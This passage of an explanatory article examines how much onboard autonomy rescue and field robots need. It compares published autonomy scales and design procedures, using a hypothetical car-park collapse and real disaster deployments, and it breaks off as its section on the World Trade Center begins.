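# How Much Autonomy Rescue and Field Robots Need, and How the Minimum Is Chosen

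## What a rescue robot decides and what its operator decides

A rescue robot is a machine that a crew sends into a place too dangerous or too narrow for people, such as a collapsed building, a mine after an explosion or a chemical plant after a fire. It usually looks around and sends back pictures, but sometimes it also has to open a valve or carry something. *Athena* (2026), a paper on a tracked rescue robot, dates the first documented use in a disaster to Chernobyl in 1986, where robots surveyed radiation and helped with the cleanup. Crews took ground robots to the ruins of the World Trade Center in 2001 and to the Fukushima nuclear plant after the 2011 accident.

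On such missions, a remote operator and the robot's onboard software divide the work. The operator makes some decisions by watching a screen and moving a joystick. The software makes others, meaning that it chooses the robot's next action without the operator's input. An autonomy level describes which decisions the robot makes without a person, listed for each function where possible.

### The machines and the crew

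Tracked ground robots run on belts, like small tanks. One common model, the PackBot 525, is about three feet long, weighs 58 pounds and has an arm that can lift up to 44 pounds, according to *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), the New York City police department's published policy on such machines. Tracked robots are stable and carry a lot, but they need a continuous strip of ground to drive on. Legged robots, mostly four-legged and about the size of a large dog, can step over a gap. They need much more sophisticated control, according to *The Current State and Future Outlook of Rescue Robotics*, by Delmerico, Mintchev and colleagues. They also carry less. Snake robots are chains of jointed segments that can enter gaps tracked and legged robots can't. Crews have used them in real disasters, but they remain a niche technology.

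Small drones avoid the ground and are fast, but they are fragile, carry few sensors and can fly only for a short time. Surmann, Daun and colleagues report in *Lessons from robot-assisted disaster response deployments* that after an apartment block fire in Essen, Germany, in 2022, a drone weighing under a kilogram inspected five apartments in a flight of four and a half minutes, while a tracked robot needed roughly 45 minutes for a single flat.

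The operator, who drives the robot or pilots the drone, is near the bottom of the chain of command. Surmann and colleagues describe joint exercises run by the German Rescue Robotics Center in which one firefighter commands the whole mission and another leads the ground-robot group. Each machine has its own operator and a safety officer. An assistant in a command vehicle collects incoming information, and a separate unit sets up the radio network. The people at the top of the chain may never have worked with a robot. During the 2021 floods at Erftstadt, the responders on site did not use the center's ground robot because they had no experience with one, and the mission commander could not tell whether deploying robots would help or get in the way.

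### Seven decisions in a collapsed car park

Suppose the top deck of a multi-storey car park has collapsed onto the decks below. The fire service has pulled its crews out because the structure is still moving. An attendant is missing, and gas is leaking from a pipe on the lowest level. The team sends in a legged robot with an arm, a thermal camera and a radio. Its operator sits in a van across the street.

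The mission is invented, but it closely resembles a real one. When a parking garage collapsed in Lower Manhattan in April 2023, the city's fire department sent in drones and a robot dog named Bergh as responders were leaving the unstable building. Crews used a thermal camera to check for trapped people while the incident commander received live updates, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023) of a press event a week later. At that event, the fire commissioner said the dog was not made for rubble piles and was mainly meant for hazardous materials. As of February 2026, the collapse was the only emergency to which the department had sent its robot dogs, according to WABC-TV's *How FDNY is using robots in firefighting* (2026).

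In the hypothetical mission, the robot or its operator has to make seven kinds of decision: how to keep balance, how to avoid obstacles, which path to take, where to search, whether a shape is a person, how to manipulate an object, and what to do when the radio or cable link to the operator fails.

A legged robot has to keep its own balance, because no person can make the adjustments fast enough over a radio. The software that places its feet typically runs 50 to 200 times a second, and the motor control beneath it up to 1,000 times, according to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026). On a tracked robot, the operator can judge whether a slope or an outstretched arm will tip it over. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes such a decision at a German chemical plant in November 2024, where a team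 had to open a valve beside a reactor containing explosive gas. Their tracked robot could have reached the valve by raising itself on its flippers, at some risk of toppling, but the team gave the arm a longer tool instead.

The car park contains lumps of concrete and hanging cables. An operator who handles these obstacles has to spot them in the camera picture and steer around them. If the robot does this instead, it measures distances with a laser scanner or depth camera, then slows, stops or swerves. Either can miss something. At the chemical plant, the operators had poor light and no collision avoidance, so they could only creep forward. Software can fail when its model of the robot is incomplete. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robot contest that a US defense research agency ran from 2019 to 2021, one tracked robot turned too close to an obstacle and snapped off the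 radio relays it was carrying. According to *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021), its developers had left the relays out of the robot's model of its own body.

There are two ways down, a cracked ramp and a stairwell. The operator can steer the robot down one of them, or mark a point on a map and let the robot find a route. The choice depends on traversability, meaning whether this particular robot can cross the ground without being damaged or getting stuck. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tele-Traversability* that the operator judges this from delayed and incomplete pictures and the robot from sensors on the spot, so the two can easily disagree. Field teams differ on whether to let the robot find the route. Lichtenfeld and colleagues needed about ten minutes to drive a short distance to a reactor whose position they already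 knew, and they think automatic driving to a marked point would have been particularly useful. The Essen team had that function but left it off because it doubted that the control system would perform well on loose ground.

The best clues about where to search may be ones the robot doesn't have. A colleague, for example, may know that the attendant usually took breaks by the lift. A robot that chooses where to search commonly uses frontier exploration, which means it heads for the boundary between mapped and unmapped areas. This covers the building but doesn't use clues like the colleague's unless someone enters them. Someone also has to answer for the search afterwards. *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (2026) lists legal responsibility and the need for plans that people can explain and audit among the reasons teams of robots are still uncommon in urban search.

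Then the thermal camera shows a warm patch behind a car, which could be the attendant or an engine. The operator can study the picture, or a detection program can label it. One of the German center's drones runs such a program on board, using laser, color and thermal data. Because missing a person is far worse than a false alarm, it makes sense for software to flag candidates and a person to rule them out. Lichtenfeld and colleagues expect detectors to perform worse on burnt and deformed objects, because training data rarely contain them. A person covered in concrete dust could well pose a similar problem.

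To close the gas valve, the operator can direct each movement of the arm, or point at the valve and leave the grasp to software. In laboratory tests of a two-armed construction robot, *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) found that pure teleoperation rarely succeeded and that dividing the work between person and robot did better and took less time. Rule-based automation did best, but under predefined, calibrated conditions that a half-buried valve doesn't offer. The chemical plant team reduced the need for precise control software by putting a loop of semi-rigid metal rope at the tip of its extension tool. The loop could pull the valve lever even when the arm was slightly out of position.

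When the radio fades out on the lowest level, the robot can only do what people decided in advance. Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service*, for its four-legged robot Spot, walks the robot back along its own path, within a limited radius. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes a more permissive rule, under which the human supervisor could grant a robot a time budget for exploring out of range. Without one, the robot turned back as soon as several connection checks in a row had failed. Another entrant's robot retraced its steps after more than ten minutes out of contact, according to *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025).

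### From direct teleoperation to full autonomy

Engineers have names for the common ways of dividing these decisions, and several published scales number them. Feng and colleagues define four modes in which a person stays involved, with full autonomy beyond the last. They stress that the modes are points on a continuum and that real systems blend them.

In direct teleoperation, a person commands every movement using the robot's camera images. On a legged robot, this means commanding the body's speed and direction, while the software places the feet. If the operator pushes the stick forward, the robot walks forward, even over the edge of the broken deck. In safeguarded teleoperation, a person still drives, but the robot blocks commands it judges dangerous. It would stop at the edge but would not plan another route.

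Shared control combines the operator's command and the robot's correction into one movement. For example, the operator may steer roughly toward a ramp while the robot adjusts the course to avoid a pillar. Feng and colleagues warn that the robot may also override a reasonable command, and that operators who experience this lose trust in it.

Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out goals by itself while a person sets priorities and can step in. The operator marks the lowest level as the priority, east side first, and watches. In the Subterranean Challenge, a tracked robot went down a flight of stairs by itself after its operator confirmed that it could, and then explored about 150 meters of the level below. Under full autonomy, the robot runs the mission with no human direction after launch. The crew would release it at the entrance and wait for it to return with a map and the position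 of anyone it found.

For the car park, the division might look like this.

| Decision | Direct teleoperation | Safeguarded teleoperation | Shared control | Supervised autonomy | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep balance (legged robot) | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| Avoid obstacles | Operator | Operator; robot can block | Both | Robot | Robot |
| Choose a path | Operator | Operator | Operator; robot adjusts | Robot | Robot |
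| Choose where to search | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator sets priorities | Robot |
| Recognize a person | Operator | Operator | Operator | Robot flags, operator confirms | Robot |
| Act on an object | Operator | Operator; robot can block | Both | Robot, once the operator approves | Robot |
| Respond to a lost link | Preset rule | Preset rule | Preset rule | Preset rule | Robot carries on |

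Few missions would stay in one column. With variable autonomy, the operator, the robot or both can change the autonomy level during a mission. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a robot team that works this way. Its robots act by themselves whenever possible, and the operator can switch from setting mission objectives to ordering single tasks or driving one robot directly. In the car park, the robot might search the open deck alone, hand control to the operator at the rubble on the ramp, and take it back below.

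### Why the choice is hard

A robot with too little onboard decision-making, such as one that only follows joystick commands, stops when it loses its radio link, and no one can go into the car park to retrieve it. Frey and colleagues conclude that robots working underground must be able to operate without human involvement, because high-bandwidth radio often cannot be set up there and cables have limited range.

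Direct teleoperation also wears out the operator, who has to watch the ground, the arm, the battery and the thermal image through a few cameras. Lichtenfeld and colleagues call it slow, prone to human error and dependent on well-trained people. Software can take over some of this work, but often only while the radio link holds. In Essen, the robot's computer built a 3D map that helped the operator through narrow gaps, but it sent the map over Wi-Fi, which was good enough for an estimated 70 percent of the time inside the building. The rest of the time, the operator drove without the map, using a more reliable second radio. At the chemical plant, the team lost all its assistance functions before the mission began, because the only radio that could cover the 200-meter safety distance could not carry their data. The corrosive air would also have threatened the sensor box.

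Giving the robot more decisions adds behavior that nobody can fully predict, test or repair on site. Even walking home has this problem. Boston Dynamics warns that AutoReturn can make the robot operate autonomously for "unexpected distances", and in the car park the path back might cross a slab that has shifted since the robot came in. Testing does not remove the uncertainty. Frey and colleagues describe a substantial gap between what legged robots can do in practice and what anyone can formally guarantee about their safety. Simple tools and learned controllers may differ most in how easily a crew can repair them. The plant's locksmith shop built the extension tool during mission preparation, and the team rehearsed the task on a similar valve in another building, but a crew at the cordon cannot correct a walking controller that learned its skills from thousands of hours of simulated experience.

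### The least that will do, and who chooses it

One answer is to give the robot minimum sufficient autonomy, which is a set of onboard decisions that meets the task's success and safety requirements but would fail them if any decision were removed. Whether a formal definition can make this precise is a harder question. If the car park robot had no person detection, the operator could still find the attendant by watching the thermal picture, as long as the link held and there was time to look. In that case, detection is not part of the minimum. The lost-link response is part of it, because without it the robot may never come back from the lowest level.

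The definition is worded as "a set" because there can be several. A robot on a cable might not need the function that returns it home, but might then need better obstacle avoidance to avoid snagging the cable. The functions needed also depend on the operating conditions, meaning the stated range of terrain, visibility, link quality and hazards in which the robot is meant to work. At the chemical plant, direct teleoperation was enough, with help from two radio repeaters, a rope loop and an employee who pointed out the right valve. But one success on one day is little evidence of how often the same arrangement would fail.

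Designers and buyers make this choice in stages. The designer first settles which decisions the robot can make, including some that no one can later switch off, such as how a legged robot keeps its balance. The buyer then narrows the options. The NYPD requires trained operators to direct its robots manually and keep continuous control, which rules out supervised autonomy even for robots capable of it. The requirement still allows some onboard decisions, such as where the department's four-legged robot places its feet.

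At the scene, a team leader or commander decides whether to send the robot in and which functions to trust that day. In the NYPD, a supervisor from one of two specialist units decides whether to use it. The operator decides, minute by minute, when to let the robot drive itself, when to take back manual control, and how long it may stay out of contact. The operator can choose only from the options that others have built, bought and allowed.

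## Autonomy scales and procedures for choosing a level

Designers often fix those options years before a crew deploys the robot. To do so, they need a way to describe how a robot and its operator divide the work, and a way to choose one division over another. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have proposed scales for describing the division and procedures for choosing it. Much of this work began with undersea vehicles, aircraft and spacecraft, and rescue robot builders have borrowed it.

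### Four scales

Many later scales descend from a list that two MIT engineers drew up for underwater machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles that search, recover objects and handle things on the seabed. They set out ten ways for a person and a computer to divide a decision:

1. The person does the whole job and leaves the computer only to carry it out.
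2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer also recommends one option, which the person may ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and must then report what it did.
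8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report.

Up to level 5, nothing happens unless the person agrees to it. At level 6, the robot acts unless the person objects in time. From level 7, the person has no say beforehand, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out afterwards. In the collapsed car park, a robot that proposes the stairwell and waits for a yes is at level 5. If it sets off after ten seconds unless the operator objects, it is at level 6. The two levels feel much alike over a good radio link, but over a bad one the level 6 robot may set off without the operator ever seeing the proposal.

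The ten-step list covers selecting and carrying out actions but leaves out most of the work of gathering and interpreting information. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, separately rate the automation of acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out, each on a scale from low to high. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, explains that the "type" of automation is the part of human information processing it supports, and the "level" is how person and machine divide control. A program that marks warm shapes in the thermal picture and leaves everything else to the operator would rate high on analysis and low on selecting an action. The model keeps the ten-step list, slightly reworded, as its scale for selecting an action.

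Neither scheme takes account of how hard the job was. A toy that circles an empty room needs no operator, and few people would call it more autonomous than a robot that crosses a burning factory with occasional help. In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a working group that tried to fix this with ALFUS, short for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems. An evaluator scores a robot on three axes:

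- mission complexity, which covers things like the number of subtasks and how much the robot must coordinate with others;
- environmental complexity, such as terrain, moving obstacles and radio conditions;
- human independence, meaning how little the robot needs its operator.

Each axis has its own measurements, and the evaluator can combine the three scores into a summary level. This level runs from 0, for remote control, to 10, for the most complex missions in extreme environments with almost no human involvement.

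Beer, Fisk and Rogers made their scale specifically for robots. They published it in a journal in 2014, after a longer Georgia Tech technical report in 2012. In *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, they reviewed research on automation and robots and found that robotics researchers used "autonomy" inconsistently. They were thinking mainly of one person with one service robot in a home or workplace, though they included search and rescue among the uses.

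The ten levels depend on who senses, plans and acts. In order, they are manual control, teleoperation, assisted teleoperation, batch processing, decision support, shared control with human initiative, shared control with robot initiative, executive control, supervisory control and full autonomy. In batch processing, the person sets the goals and the plan, and the robot executes it. Under executive control, the person gives only a general goal, and the robot plans. Under supervisory control, the robot does everything while the person keeps watching and can override it. "Shared control" in this scale means that the robot does the task and a person steps in when needed or when the robot asks for help. Engineers also use the term for blended driving, which is closer to this scale's assisted teleoperation.

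### One mapping flight, four ratings

Drone squads made about 600 flights over the Champlain Towers South apartment building in Surfside, Florida, after it collapsed in 2021. *Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR*, a set of slides by Murphy, a disaster roboticist at Texas A&M University, sorts the flights into four purposes. Only the mapping flights count as autonomous, and people still had to process the pictures by hand.

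Suppose a pilot maps a similar site. She draws a box around it on a tablet, the software lays out parallel flight lines, and she checks them and presses start. The drone takes off, photographs the ruin and lands while she watches, ready to pause it. A colleague loads the photographs onto a laptop, assembles them into a map and takes it to the commander. Here is one reasonable way to rate that flight on the four scales.

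| Scale | Rating | What the rating depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 1 for choosing the area, 5 for the flight lines, 7 for each turn and photograph | Which decision the rater looks at |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | High for acquiring information, low for analysis, middling for selecting an action, high for carrying it out | Where the rater draws the line between the flight and the map |
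| ALFUS | High human independence, low mission complexity, low environmental complexity; modest overall | How the rater weights the axes |
| Beer, Fisk and Rogers | Batch processing (4th), executive control (8th) or supervisory control (9th) | Whether the box is a plan or a goal, and whether watching counts as supervision |

On the last scale, the same drone could rate as low as the fourth level or as high as the ninth, depending on whether the box counts as a plan that the drone just executes or as a goal that the software plans for when it lays out the lines. On ALFUS, the drone's overall score would rise if it could fly the same pattern inside the garage, even though the pilot would do exactly as much as before. The working group intended this, but a buyer who wants to know how many pilots to train could easily misread the score.

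The ratings also differ in how much they help the commander. According to Murphy, processing the data for rapid distribution at Surfside was harder than flying the drones. Of the four scales, only the one that rates analysis separately shows that bottleneck clearly. None of them would explain why the squads passed over a model with the most advanced obstacle avoidance in favor of general-purpose drones that were reliable, easy to carry and recharge, and cheap enough to lose.

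### Procedures that start from the operator

A rating describes an existing robot design. To help designers choose a design, Parasuraman and colleagues added a procedure to their model. The designer proposes a type and level of automation and predicts its effect on the operator's mental workload, situation awareness (understanding of what is happening around the robot), complacency (a habit of no longer checking the machine) and skills, which can fade without use. For levels that pass, the designer then considers how reliable the automation is and the consequences of a wrong decision. The designer revises proposals that do badly.

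In the car park, person-detection software that flags warm shapes saves the operator from staring at a gray picture for an hour. But an operator who watches only for flags will probably miss any casualty the software misses. Because a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the procedure would favor a high level of autonomy for analysis, with the software set to flag even doubtful shapes, and a low level for the decision to rule a shape out.

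The result is a range of levels, from the point where automation starts to help the operator to the point where it starts to do harm. The second round determines which level in that range to use, so this is a best-fit procedure. The lower bound is based on the operator's performance, and a mission might need more onboard decision-making than that, or less.

US aviation guidance is stricter. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation*, a chapter of design rules, allows designers to automate a function only if this improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement, situation awareness or performance. The rule limits how much designers can automate and makes manual control the default. Designers of rescue robots could hardly follow it literally, because they often automate a function to reduce the operator's involvement. For example, a robot that walks home after losing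 its link operates for a while without human involvement. The rule makes more sense where a trained person is always present and connected, as in a cockpit.

Beer and colleagues wanted to replace the question of what a robot can do with "what should a robot do, and to what extent." Under their 2014 guidelines, the designer asks what the task is, which parts of it the robot should sense, plan or carry out, and how well the robot can do those parts. The designer then places the robot on the ten-level scale, considers how that level would affect the people involved, including their trust, acceptance and situation awareness, and tries again if the effects look bad.

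The answers depend on how critical the task is, who is accountable for it and how complex the environment is. In the car park these factors conflict, because accountability is a reason to leave the search plan with the operator, while the lack of radio in the basement is a reason to put it on the robot. The guidelines make this conflict visible but include no rule for settling it. Beer and colleagues say that choosing the appropriate autonomy "is not an exact science." The designer has to judge which level fits best.

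### NASA's questionnaire, applied to driving to a waypoint

NASA engineers went further and produced numbers. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski (2003), in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, objected that the literature they had reviewed treated complete autonomy as the goal of every system, and they wanted to know how autonomous each function should be. According to Hart's *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions*, this mattered to NASA because the program for its planned Crew Exploration Vehicle required more automation than any earlier NASA vehicle had, including automated docking. Hart adds that studies of spacecraft development often named the division of authority between people and computers as a main driver of cost, safety and mission success.

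The method divides every function into four stages, which are observe, orient, decide and act. Each stage has its own scale from 1, where the person does everything, to 8, where the computer does everything and shows the person nothing. People who know the function fill in a questionnaire, and their answers are used to set two limits. The trust limit is the highest level at which they would rely on the software. It depends on how difficult and well understood the function is, how much experience anyone has with automating it, and whether a person could override the software. The cost-benefit limit is the highest level worth paying for. It depends on how often the function comes up, how much time and work it takes, and what the software would cost.

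One example is driving to a known waypoint, which the chemical plant team would have liked its robot to do by itself. The first step is to define the function narrowly enough to rate. Here the robot must drive from its current position to a point the operator has marked on an existing map, over firm ground, at walking pace or slower, with a working link. Choosing the point and operating the valve at the end are separate functions.

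Then come the limits for each stage. These are illustrative numbers for a rescue robot, not NASA's.

| Stage | Trust limit | Cost-benefit limit | Lower of the two | What that means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | 5 | 6 | 5 | The robot gathers sensor data and shows the operator a filtered version |
| Orient | 4 | 6 | 4 | The robot analyzes the ground ahead, and the operator interprets the result |
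| Decide | 5 | 3 | 3 | Both rank the possible routes, and the operator's ranking wins |
| Act | 6 | 7 | 6 | The robot drives, reports what it does and accepts an override |

For observing, filtering is valuable because the link carries little data, but the trust limit is lower because a laser scanner can miss a thin cable. The trust limit is lower still for orienting, because a robot can recognize a wall fairly easily but has trouble judging whether a wet metal plate will hold it. For deciding, the level is limited by low benefit rather than trust, since a sophisticated route planner isn't worth the money if there are only two ways across the site. Acting scores highest because following a line on firm ground is well-understood engineering and a slow robot is easy to stop.

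Taking the lower limit each time gives 5, 4, 3 and 6. The operator looks at the filtered picture and picks a route, which the robot then drives. An engineer could turn this division of work directly into requirements, which would be much harder with a single label such as "level 5." Averaging the four numbers would lose the most useful part of the result.

The answer holds only for the conditions in the definition. On loose rubble, where the Essen team left such a function off, the trust limit for acting would drop. Losing the link is worse, because both the orient and the decide stage then depend on an operator who can't see or answer. The cost-benefit limits would rise sharply, since the alternative is a stranded robot, but the trust limits would stay the same. The procedure would then give a level at which the robot cannot finish the job. The sensible response is to change the mission,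 for example by laying a cable or keeping the robot within radio range.

Both of the method's limits are upper limits, so the lower one is the most autonomy the team can justify. The engineers then adopt this maximum as the right level, but the calculation doesn't establish whether the mission would have succeeded with less. The mission at the chemical plant did succeed with less, with an operator driving by camera. To find a minimum, someone would have to add a third number for each stage, the level below which the mission fails, and reject any design where that number is higher than either limit.

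### Interdependence analysis

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from how team members depend on one another, whereas the procedures described so far assign each function, or a stage of one, to a level. The designer breaks a task into subtasks and then into the capacities each one requires, such as seeing a valve or turning it. For each capacity, the designer marks whether each possible performer can provide it alone, can provide it but not reliably, can only contribute to it, or cannot provide it. The designer then marks whether help from the other team members is impossible, necessary, or useful for speed or reliability.

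In the chemical plant example, the robot can reach the valves but can't tell which of several similar ones is right. The operator, who sees them through a camera, can't tell either, but a plant employee can. A ten-level scale has no place for the employee because it only divides work between a person and a computer. In an interdependence table, the employee appears as a supporter whose help is necessary, so the designer learns that the system needs a way for the employee to see the camera picture and point out the right valve.

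Johnson and colleagues derive interface requirements from such dependencies. Team members must be able to observe one another's state, predict what the others will do next and direct them when necessary. For driving to a waypoint, the interface might show the operator the robot's estimated position and planned path, and let the operator drag that path to one side.

The table gives a set of workable arrangements, often several for the same task, so that the team has another way to finish when one fails. It doesn't produce an autonomy level, and it has no formula for picking the best arrangement. Still, of all these procedures it comes closest to finding a minimum. If no person can provide a capacity or help with it, for instance because the link is down, the robot must have it. If a person can provide it well enough, the designer can leave it off the robot, unless that person would have too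 many other tasks at the same moment.

### The Defense Science Board's objection

An influential task force co-chaired by Murphy wanted to get rid of levels altogether. It was set up by the Defense Science Board, which gives independent advice to the US Secretary of Defense. The task force reviewed many of the studies on levels of autonomy that the Pentagon had paid for. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), called the studies "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process" and in some ways counterproductive.

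The main complaint was that levels draw attention to the computer, although the computer and the operator do the job together. Designers who follow the levels add one computer function after another and neglect what connects them. The services then need extra staff to fill the gaps. Operators and commanders also lack displays confirming that the machine is still following the mission's priorities, and the task force argued that they will not trust the machine without such displays.

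The task force also criticized levels for implying that machine intelligence comes in discrete grades and that a class of vehicle can run at one grade for an entire mission. A mission consists of many functions, some in sequence and some at the same time, and each can have its own division of labor between human and machine at a given moment. A system can therefore be at several levels at once, as the mapping drone was.

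The task force did not blame Sheridan for this, saying he had offered a vocabulary for describing who was doing what at any given time during a mission. Planners later read the levels as steps of increasing difficulty and used them as milestones in development roadmaps. The services, and even groups within a single service, spent significant time and money on competing definitions.

A final criticism was that autonomy scales can encourage fear. If the top level is a machine by itself, commanders start to think of autonomy as "us versus the computer." The task force answered that no system is fully autonomous, any more than a soldier is, because people always supervise it to some degree. This is compatible with the usual engineering sense of full autonomy, in which people still decide to launch the robot and set the limits of what it may do.

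### What the Board proposed in place of levels

The task force recommended looking at every design from three directions. One is the chain of command, or "echelons." A vehicle operator handles movement, sensors and communications. A team leader plans, replans and coordinates several vehicles. A mission commander assesses the whole situation and deals with contingencies. At each echelon, the designer lists the cognitive functions (the thinking that has to be done) and assigns each to a person, a computer or both. In the car park, automatic driving helps the operator in the van, but the fire commander needs to know which floors the robot has searched. Listing the functions at each echelon would reveal this need, which is often overlooked.

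The designer also goes through the mission by phase, from initiation through implementation to termination. The task force thought most effort had gone into implementation, and only into the part of it where things go as planned. Before launch, software can also help prepare contingency plans and set the limits of what the machine may decide. At the end of the mission, it can bring the vehicle home and sort the data.

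The remaining view covers five trade-offs in which an improvement in one place can cause trouble in another. The last column gives hypothetical examples from rescue work.

| Trade-off | What the designer must balance | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Best results in expected conditions against coping with surprises | Brittleness | A controller tuned on intact stairs meets a missing step |
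| Plans | Following a plan efficiently against noticing that it no longer holds | The robot sticks to a wrong plan | The robot walks home across a slab that has shifted |
| Impact | Central against distributed decisions | High cost of coordination | Three robots wait for one supervisor to assign them floors |
| Perspectives | The local view against the overall picture | Too much data, slower decisions | The commander gets six video feeds and no floor plan |
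| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | Cooperation breaks down | A robot explores one more room and has no battery left to return |

The evidence for these side effects came from military aircraft. The task force reported that the extra data Predator drones collected required 30 percent more analysts, yet only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. A fire department can't estimate its own staffing from these figures. But Murphy described the same pattern at Surfside, where automating one job created another because someone still had to turn the pictures into maps.

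The framework gives designers a checklist for debating which allocation fits best, but it doesn't set a minimum or maximum level of autonomy. A designer comparing two allocations gets a list of warning signs, such as higher training costs than promised or occasional surprising breakdowns, and most of these appear only after people have started using the system. The task force acknowledged part of the problem when it said that balancing fitness would require a formal measure of brittleness.

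The task force also found that the military was not using functions that already worked, such as automated takeoff and landing, waypoint navigation, path planning and automatic return to base after a lost link. Soldiers typically flew small drones by direct teleoperation or with a few GPS waypoints, often with one person flying and another watching the video. The task force believed that existing software would let one part-time operator look after several aircraft. It attributed the failure to use these functions to poor design, hurried deployment and operators' lack of trust.

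This finding rests on what the members saw and heard up to October 2011, and they did not count how many systems had such functions or how often crews switched them off. It also applies only partly to ground robots, which have to find their way back through the same rubble, while a drone can usually fly home through empty air. Even so, the finding is useful for choosing a minimum, because it shows that a crew can end up below that level when an inexpensive, proven function is missing or switched off, even though the technology exists.

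### Why some researchers keep the scales

The dispute continued after 2012. According to EE World's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to it, which opened with a paper by David Kaber of North Carolina State University on what such frameworks assume. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, defended the levels in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*.

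One argument for keeping autonomy scales is that people need words for the levels between manual control and full autonomy. In air traffic control, for example, controllers and pilots have argued for years about whether the human should stay "in the loop." SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, treats this as a debate about which level to use rather than a choice between two options. Its article places the new decision aids for controllers at levels 2 to 5, so a controller can immediately see that the software will suggest actions and at most carry them out after approval. Explaining this in terms of cognitive functions would take longer.

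Scales also let researchers compare experiments. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments, which required ordering the automation in each from less to more. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when it failed, especially if it had been selecting actions rather than only analyzing information. The experiments did not involve rescue robots in rubble, so they are better evidence that a scale is useful than that a rescue robot should have a particular level of autonomy.

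Defenders can also accept half of the Board's case. A single number for a whole robot and a whole mission is misleading, as the mapping flight shows. But Parasuraman and colleagues had already rated four functions separately in 2000, and NASA's method rated every stage of every function. A designer can repeat these ratings for each phase of a mission, or build a robot whose level changes along the way, as the MOSAIC team did. The objection to one fixed level has little force against scales used this way. The complaint about attention is harder to answer, because even a careful table of levels describes how much the computer does and may leave out the display that lets the operator notice when the computer is wrong.

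Shneiderman (2020) challenged a different assumption, that more automation means less human control, as it does on Sheridan and Verplank's list. He proposed separate axes for automation and human control, and argued that designers should aim high on both. For example, software that holds a drone's position in gusty wind makes constant corrections that no pilot could match, and gives the pilot more control over where the camera points than without it. This approach works less well once the communication link is lost, because the operator then has no control.

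### What concepts can settle without a test

A table that assigns each function to the operator or the robot can rule out some arrangements before the mission. For example, an operator cannot balance a legged robot over a radio link or approve a route while out of contact. The table also shows which functions no one has assigned. A team might find that it never decided what the robot should do when the radio signal fades. Making the table takes very little effort and can prevent the loss of a robot.

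A procedure for choosing a level can't supply the numbers that go into its tables. A trust limit of 4 or 6 is an opinion until someone has driven the robot over that kind of ground many times and counted the failures. Predictions about operators are no more reliable. Jamieson and Skraaning, who criticize the levels approach, agreed with Kaber that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the gap between prediction and observation is frustrating. They wanted researchers to leave constrained, artificial situations and study the problems facing designers of real systems. Taylor goes further and blames much of automation's harm to efficiency, performance and safety on designers who fix its type and level in advance.

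The NASA method sets an upper limit on autonomy, and the psychologists' methods look for the most suitable level. Interdependence analysis comes closer to finding the minimum, because it identifies the capabilities a robot must have, but none of these procedures was designed for that purpose. A few researchers have approached the problem mathematically. All of the procedures depend on people's estimates of what a robot can do on particular terrain.

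## Field reports from earthquakes and collapsed buildings

Some of those estimates can come from disasters where crews have already used robots. The teams often publish accounts of which robots they took, who drove them, what broke and what they found. Five accounts cover disasters from the World Trade Center in 2001 to the Venezuelan coast in 2026. In all five, a person drove every ground robot using images from its camera.

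| Deployment | Robots and task | Autonomy level | Reason given for that level | Main limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2001 | Small tracked robots; search gaps in the rubble | Direct teleoperation | Complex surroundings, poor sensors, rescuers' distrust | Snagged cables, heat, one lost link | Remains, but no survivors |
| Mirandola, 2012 | Tracked robot and drone; inspect two churches | Direct teleoperation; partly automated flight | Team took only functions it considered robust | Overloaded operators, high rubble | Pictures and 3D maps of the damage |
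| Amatrice, 2016 | Two tracked robots, three drones; model two churches | Direct teleoperation; piloted drones | None | Unstable ground robots, short flights | 3D models of both churches |
| Mexico City, 2017 | Snake robot; search an apartment building | Direct teleoperation | None | Access to sites, no microphone | No survivors |
| La Guaira, 2026 | Snake robots; search several sites | Direct teleoperation | None | Breakdowns, power, communications, transport | No survivors; helped rule out locations |

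Three of the five teams did not say why they drove by hand, perhaps because the choice seemed too obvious to explain. For anyone choosing an autonomy level, the reason is more useful than the choice itself, because driving by hand reflects experience with an automatic function only if the team tried that function and switched it off.

### New York, 2001

The first known use of robots for urban search and rescue was at the World Trade Center, where the first robots arrived on the evening of September 11. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) describes the period up to September 21, while rescuers still hoped to find survivors. Murphy led one of the four robot teams on the site, and her group kept the records for all four.

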